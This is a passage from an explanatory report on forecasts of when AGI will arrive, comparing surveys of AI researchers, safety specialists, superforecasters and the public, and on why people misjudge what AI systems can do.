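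Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The researchers' forecasts for other tasks, including physical work such as wiring a house, may still turn out to be reasonable.

### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes, surveyed attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. They defined AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that could do more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

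The median respondent gave a 25% chance of this by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The group agreed far more closely than the AI researchers had, and the middle half of respondents put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036.

Much of that agreement probably comes from who attended. The organisers chose whom to invite, and one critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. People who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Many experts who worry mainly about present harms call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a meeting. The result is therefore good evidence of what this community believes, but weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

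We can't attribute the whole 14-year gap between 2033 and 2047 to selection. The safety specialists answered more than two years after the AI researchers, whose forecast had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The specialists' definition was also easier to meet because it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs. But it includes physical work, and one respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

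The two groups differ more on danger. The median safety specialist put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about similar outcomes, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Safety specialists who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

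### Would more scaling lead to AGI, and is it already here?

AI companies made most of their progress in the early 2020s by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

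This figure doesn't show that AGI is a long way off, though people often cite it as evidence of that. A researcher could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within five years. It's also difficult to say whether events have proved the 76% wrong, because companies have changed their methods as well as scaling them up, for example by training models to reason through long problems and use software tools. Whether the models of late 2026 come from the "current approaches" of early 2025 is partly a matter of opinion.

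Some experts think AGI already exists. A comment article in *Nature* made this argument in February 2026. They point out that we call people generally intelligent without expecting them to be good at everything, and that chatbots cover a wider range of subjects than any one person does. If AGI means the breadth of a typical educated adult, there is a strong case that today's models qualify.

Sceptics answer that breadth of knowledge isn't enough for AI to count as general. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Tests of ordinary work also support the sceptics. None of the six models in Epoch AI's office tests met its standard for a satisfactory office employee, though a person who knew as much as these models probably would.

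Both sides can accept all the test results and still disagree about whether "general" refers to range alone or also requires reliability and independence. Further tests of today's models would not settle that. The AAAI question is different because respondents were predicting what one method can achieve. The two issues are easy to confuse in public debate, where "AGI is here" and "this technology will never get us to AGI" sound like contradictory claims about the same system.

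Forecasters sometimes leave AGI undefined, which makes their predictions impossible to check. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of the forecast, Lee (2026) asks how anyone could grade it a year later. Benaich does grade earlier predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee contrasts "AGI 2027" with the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which used a demanding definition of AGI and gave a median date of 2050.

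### The range in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Two days later, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The table lists these forecasts beside those from earlier groups.

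| Who | Asked in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| AI safety specialists | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 job roles better and more cheaply | Median 2033 |
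| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because most of the difference between their dates could come from their definitions. An AI that thinks as well as a typical person might exist in 2027, while surgeons and electricians keep their jobs for another decade or more.

But Erdil disagrees about the facts with the experts in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, who say that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. They argue that AI is speeding up research on AI, which could create a runaway loop. Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that such a loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median researcher surveyed in 2023 was also cautious, giving roughly even odds that the argument for a runaway loop was broadly correct, but only a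 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence.

Experts also disagree about the extent to which better test scores lead to wider changes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects AGI much sooner than Erdil does. Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between their views, because forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well at predicting AI's progress in 2025 as those who expected it later.

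Because many experts use the same few trends, their predicted dates can change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He moved the date because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and because he lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

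The longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours, so it must double a little over ten times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves roughly 15 months over those doublings. Dividing the required horizon by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. New data can correct the estimated doubling time, but the horizon that an automated coder needs is a judgement, and Kokotajlo cut it by two-thirds because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Voss's October 2026 headline still uses Kokotajlo's January forecast, which delayed AGI to 2034.

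Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. They argue that people who expect AGI to take decades would have to revise their assumptions if AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. METR's 50% horizon is already about a week and doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass two weeks by about March 2027. Those who expect a long wait could still reply that METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, and that succeeding half the time isn't the same as doing the job.

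## How far apart are the public and experts when they answer the same question?

Only a few research teams have asked both the public and experts the same or nearly the same question about AI. In 2018, Americans expected advanced AI decades sooner than AI researchers did. Since 2025, Americans have mostly expected slower progress than experts, although the newer questions are about much more specific events.

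### The public's early date in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran GovAI's 2018 survey, compared the forecasts of their 2,000 American respondents with those of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016, using the same method as Grace's team to combine them. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026 for the public and by 2061 for the researchers.

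Different definitions probably explain some of that 35-year gap. GovAI asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, while the researchers' definition required them to beat all humans at all tasks. The median human can't perform surgery or audit a company, so a machine could meet GovAI's definition without being competent at either.

Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definitions explain the gap, because it is so large and because their 2017 pilot gave similar results. They say the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording they print is about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is no stricter than the main survey's wording. The pilot therefore can't rule out the definitions as the cause. They also cite a study by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, which is better evidence. The median expert in that study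 gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2061, and the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI and may not resemble the public, but a 22-year gap suggests that laypeople really expected advanced AI sooner.

It is too early to say which group was right. Machines in 2026 can't do almost all economically relevant tasks, which include nursing, cooking and mending roofs, but a 50% forecast can be sound even if the event doesn't happen. By 2023 the researchers had moved towards the public, with a 50% date of 2047. The public's date will prove closer than the researchers' earlier date of 2061 only if machines that meet GovAI's definition arrive before about 2043.

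### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most careful comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Roughly every month, the institute sends the same forecasting questions and background information to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It plans to run the panel for at least three years, score the answers as outcomes become known, and award prizes for accuracy.

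*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, most of them prominent enough for a government to consult. Of those who responded to the first wave, 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents and 14% of invitees. Weighting the answers to correct for both differences hardly changed the main results.

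The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in the institute's earlier, more demanding projects on a paid survey website. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public group to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't remove the other ways in which people willing to spend half an hour forecasting drug sales for $8 differ from the rest of the public.

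Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them, more in 21%, and about the same in 9%. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, most of which asked about several dates and several levels of probability, so they aren't independent tests.

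The gap is also small compared with the disagreement within each group. On average, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. The table lists some of the larger differences between the two groups' medians.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | Capability |
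| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% | Mostly adoption |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10% | 18% | Adoption |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% | Both |
| The same share, 2040 | 15% | 25% | Both |

Only the FrontierMath row is purely about what AI can do. Someone might think that AI drives as well as a person and still doubt that many cities will allow driverless taxis by 2030. Part of the gap may therefore come from disagreement about how quickly companies and governments will adopt AI, and the public could know as much about that as computer scientists do.

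Experts from different professions gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Where they differed, they usually expected less progress. For driverless taxis, for example, their median forecast was 8%.

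### The "rapid progress" question

The public seemed to expect faster AI progress than the experts did on one of LEAP's broadest questions. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average member of the public gave this scenario a 26% chance and the average expert 23%.

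Those numbers aren't the chances of rapid progress. The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that this is a forecast of a vote, and that a careful respondent would give a different number for it. Take someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That person's expected vote share is

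0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

and 36% is also the answer that would score best under LEAP's rules. The calculation works in reverse as well. Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a chance of only about 4%.

Few respondents are likely to have worked this out. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The researchers also mixed it up. The text of their paper treated the answers as probabilities, and a footnote described yet another question.

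The institute corrected the wording, and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored without an agreed way to decide whether it happened, and that a vote of the panel provides one. They also argued that the mistake has no large effect on their five main findings. titotal accepts both points but thinks LEAP should also have asked directly how likely rapid progress is. That seems right, since most readers want that figure.

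Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objects that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less had no scenario that fitted their view.

The three-point difference between the public and the experts is therefore almost no evidence about which group expects faster progress. The question was confusing, and the two groups' mistakes would cancel out only if both had misread it in the same way. That is doubtful, because experts were predicting how their own colleagues would vote, while the public was predicting the votes of strangers.

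### The spring 2026 forecasts

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much clearer question about capability. Respondents forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

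The three groups had almost the same expectations for the near future. The longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, experts 3.4 and the public 3. Their forecasts differed more after that. The public's medians of 3 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037 imply that the horizon doubles about every eight years. The experts' medians imply a doubling about every three years, and the superforecasters' every 20 months. These rates are rough because each median comes from a separate question, and the same person needn't have given both. But all three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, since their forecasts for 2026 alone implied a doubling about every seven to eight months.

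No such slowdown has happened. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of just over 3 hours had already passed the public's forecast for December. If the 80% horizon has since grown as fast as the 50% horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours around October 2026. At half that speed, it would reach eight hours in about March 2027. The exact month could differ because METR's newest figures are less certain than its earlier ones. Even so, the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks the closest of the three, and the public's forecast of 2037 looks about a decade too late.

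The eighth wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents answered on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table shows the average level each group expected.

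| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months the superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts, while the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer. The scale measures impact, so someone could raise their estimate of what AI can do without changing their answer.

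### Forecasts and events in mathematics and programming

FrontierMath is the best test so far of a question on which the public and experts clearly differed. The baseline score at the time of the LEAP survey was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by then. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, so a model has almost certainly passed 90% on the easier tiers the forecasts covered. The experts' forecasts were closer than the public's, but both were far too low.

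In late 2025, experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, and a reader commented that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15, 3 of which earlier models had already solved between them. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

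The public, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers when LEAP asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

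On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September.

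The proof makes the experts' 2040 forecast look fairly good and their 2027 forecast look poor. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. When an event happens, a 60% forecast scores 0.16, a 20% forecast 0.64 and a 10% forecast 0.81. The median expert was right that AI would probably do this, but expected it to take until the 2030s.

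The institute's scoring of the early dates will depend on what it counts as solving a problem. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication to award a prize, and many of the forecasters who gave low chances thought this made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible however good AI became. If the question requires an award, forecasters who gave low chances for 2027 may have been correctly forecasting the Clay Institute's procedure. AI's share of the work is less likely to be a problem. One forecaster noted that the criteria require a contribution that was probably impossible without AI, and Claude's part in the Riemann proof seems to meet that requirement.

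Because all three groups gave similar answers, we can't use the proof to tell whether the public or the experts were closer, but it is more useful for comparing individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the solutions count by that date, the optimists gave what happened at least five times the probability that the pessimists did. That is a good reason to take the optimists more seriously about mathematics, but a weaker reason to trust them about driverless taxis.

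In their written reasons, optimistic forecasters often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who claimed in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. One pessimist cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. DeepMind's forecast was off by only about two months, although it was OpenAI that released the solution.

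The forecasts missed in the same direction on FrontierMath, programming, time horizons and the Millennium problems. That is much harder to put down to bad luck than a single miss, since one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. The misses aren't independent, though, because they all involve work that a computer can check. They are strong evidence that experts and the public underestimated AI at that kind of work, but very little evidence about whether either group is wrong about drugs, taxis or office jobs.

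### Expectations of good and harm

The largest gaps between the public and experts are in attitudes. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports paired surveys from 2024 in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. On how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect. The two groups nearly agreed about elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

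The 39-point gap on AI's overall effect doesn't show that the public rates AI's capabilities lower than experts do. Someone may expect a negative effect because they believe AI will be capable enough to take people's jobs. In the same surveys, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

A few of Pew's other questions are closer to measuring beliefs about AI's capabilities, and which group expected more from AI depended on the question. Experts were much more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% of experts, 33% of the public), probably because they were more confident in driverless trucks. But 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely.

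LEAP asked a similar question about AI's overall effect in spring 2026, and 57.5% of experts expected a positive one, almost the same as in Pew's survey. Among the public, 42% did, compared with 17% in Pew's survey two years earlier. Warmer public opinion doesn't explain that gap, since Gallup found Americans' views of AI getting worse. Different answer options may explain some of it, because Pew let people choose "equally positive and negative", and a third of the public did. LEAP's public group is probably also friendlier to AI than ordinary Americans are. If so, its forecasts of AI's abilities may not be typical either.

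A German study found a gap in the same direction as Pew's surveys did. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated a random selection from 71 scenarios for the next ten years, such as AI tutoring students or AI destroying humanity. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The public was more worried about the most extreme dangers, such as a total loss of human control, which the experts considered very unlikely.

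Expected benefits also affected the experts' overall judgment of a scenario about three times as strongly as risks did, while the public gave risks much more weight than the experts did. The news coverage is from July 2026, but the data are from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and both groups may have changed their minds since.

### Has the gap changed direction since 2018?

In 2018 the median American gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. In 2026 the median member of LEAP's public panel didn't expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037. Software is a small part of economically relevant work, so if we take both answers at face value, Americans seem to have become far more sceptical during eight years of rapid progress.

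That is hard to believe, especially since Gallup found that the public's ratings of AI's abilities rose slightly between 2023 and 2026. A better explanation is that people use a looser standard for a broad idea such as "high-level machine intelligence" than for a task with a length and a success rate. The public may always have expected more than experts on broad questions and less on precise ones. Zhang and Dafoe's question was broad, while most LEAP questions call for a number that someone can later look up. Pew's question on whether AI will think on its own is also broad, and the public again expected more than the experts.

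A May 2024 survey on a different topic suggests that the gap can disappear when neither group has much evidence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Both groups gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance. The question wasn't about capability, but most of the public thought that AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while most researchers did not. People who hold that view have a reason to expect AI to take longer to do those jobs.

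AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence also moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, which would shrink the 2018 gap even if the public's views had stayed the same. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers too, whom Grace and colleagues didn't survey.

LEAP's public group clearly expects slower progress than its experts on most measurable questions, and the German study makes it more likely that this caution isn't limited to one American panel. We don't know whether the public ever expected faster progress than experts on questions like these, because nobody asked both groups such questions in 2018. There is therefore at most a 50% chance that the two groups really switched positions, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask both of them GovAI's 2018 question again.

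## Why do people misjudge what an AI system can do?

Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people judge most of its abilities from a few answers they have seen, what they have read about it, or an idea of how it works. Any of these can mislead them. Even professionals who use AI every day misjudge what it can do.

### Inferring one skill from another

People learn skills in a fairly fixed order, so success on a hard task is good evidence that someone can do easier ones, and failure on an easy task suggests they will fail harder ones. A manager who learns that a new employee can do calculus can safely assume that the employee can add fractions. Language models don't acquire skills in the same order, and a model that proves theorems can still fail a simple question about drying shirts.

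Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this kind of inference about AI. They define the human generalization function as how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. They recruited people on Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise the estimate.

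The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, since people learn little about arithmetic ability from an answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the next questions. The resulting 18,972 judgements are good for studying how people generalise but not how often they do, because the researchers deliberately looked for pairs that change beliefs.

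People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failure than to success. The average predicted chance of a changed belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

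These inferences matter because people decide which work to give an AI. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, but Vafa and colleagues score a model on the questions that people would choose for it:

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of model f's work that consists of question x, t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all questions. For a better model, t is 1 for more questions. But its good answers can also lead people to give it more questions that it gets wrong, which raises h for those questions.

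Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A weak model can do only arithmetic, and the user notices this. A stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails every single-variable question, even though students learn that subject first. After seeing it solve a multivariable problem, the user assumes it can do all three subjects.

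| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers if given all 300 questions | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user actually gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers on those | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers on those | 0 | 100 |
| Share correct | 100% | 67% |
| Net value if an error costs as much as a correct answer gains | 100 | 100 |
| Net value if an error costs three times as much | 100 | −100 |

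The strong model is at least as good on every question, but the user is worse off with it whenever an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. A user who knew about the gap in its abilities would withhold the single-variable questions and get 200 correct answers with no errors.

The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker than the example. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, using BERT's predictions in place of live users. GPT-4 scored best when errors and correct answers counted equally, but worst when an error counted 99 times as much, as it might in medicine. In that second test, however, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

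*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that one reason people misjudge AI is probably that they assume what is hard for people is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it. Other participants predicted ChatGPT's results for money. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, and they lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

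Parents reacted similarly to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Some parents saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless but stranger answers, comparable to recommending a baby food in reply to the same question. Of the parents who saw the strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so a strange mistake was poor evidence that the chatbot was bad.

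Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed since. More recent work suggests the habit persists. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people treated AI agents as one unified intelligence even when they saw evidence against it. The exception was people whose first experience exposed a weakness, and they went on to underestimate the system. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predicted one another's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

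Exams designed for people can mislead researchers for the same reason. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such an exam measures a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. In its tests, even models with high benchmark scores had many cases where they correctly answered questions that would show understanding in a person but had not grasped the concept.

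### Judging by the version one has used

People also disagree about AI because they have used different systems. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, described this in an April 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Many people, Karpathy wrote, had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and let it shape their view of AI too much. They laugh at its invented facts, or at videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode can't work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Others, he wrote, pay for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and watch them finish programming work that they would expect to take days or weeks.

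Both groups describe what they saw accurately. Willison adds that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o generation, though people might expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. The car wash question is also easy for people, so a viewer who judges AI as they would judge a person will take the failure as strong evidence against all its other abilities.

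Karpathy argues that people who pay for the best model can still miss the difference, because recent progress has been much faster in programming, mathematics and research than in writing or everyday advice. He attributes this mainly to how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can immediately check whether a program works by running its tests, so a company can score a huge number of attempts automatically. Judging whether a letter is tactful is much harder. He also says that technical work earns AI companies more money, so they put most of their effort there.

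Karpathy was generalising from what he saw on social media, but his account of where progress has been fastest fits the test results, which are much stronger for mathematics and programming than for office work. His account also explains how two intelligent people with the same subscription can disagree sharply about AI, if one uses it to write software and the other asks it for recipes.

Data on which models people use support part of the account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed in August 2025 that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had recently risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the paid Plus plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and they were far better than OpenAI's standard models at mathematics and programming. Willison (2025), who quotes the figures,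 notes how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a better model.

The brand people use is less informative. In February 2026, 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Epoch AI found that 3.0% to 4.4% of adults used Claude in a given week that March and April. Only some Claude users use Claude Code, one of Karpathy's two examples, so few Americans had first-hand experience of it. Neither survey shows how many people used Codex, which is made by the same company as ChatGPT.

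Some workers get access to better AI tools through their employers. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who used AI for work, 33% used a service their employer provided, 11% used both an employer's service and their own, and 50% used a personal subscription or none at all. The last group includes both people who pay for a strong model and people on a free plan, so up to half of respondents could be judging AI by a free version.

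Free users can see more of what AI can do than when Karpathy wrote, because OpenAI now gives them unlimited text chats with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button that makes it spend longer on hard questions. But Altman's figures give reason to doubt that most people will press the button.

### What people read and hear about AI

Journalists and AI companies often say that a model "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics argue that this language leads people to overestimate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026.

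Hou and colleagues had most participants read seven or eight pages of published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. They had edited the articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version says nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other says nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

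The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured no effect. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI would equal human teachers, was inconclusive.

After reading the articles on catastrophic risk, people became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, with very strong evidence for both changes. But their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly moved, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no change. The articles seem to have changed attitudes to AI more than beliefs about what it can do, which isn't surprising, since they were about danger, not jobs. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of a group that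 read something else, so the changes could partly reflect the different questions in the two surveys.

A single reading session also can't show how years of headlines affect readers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have an effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a whole population.

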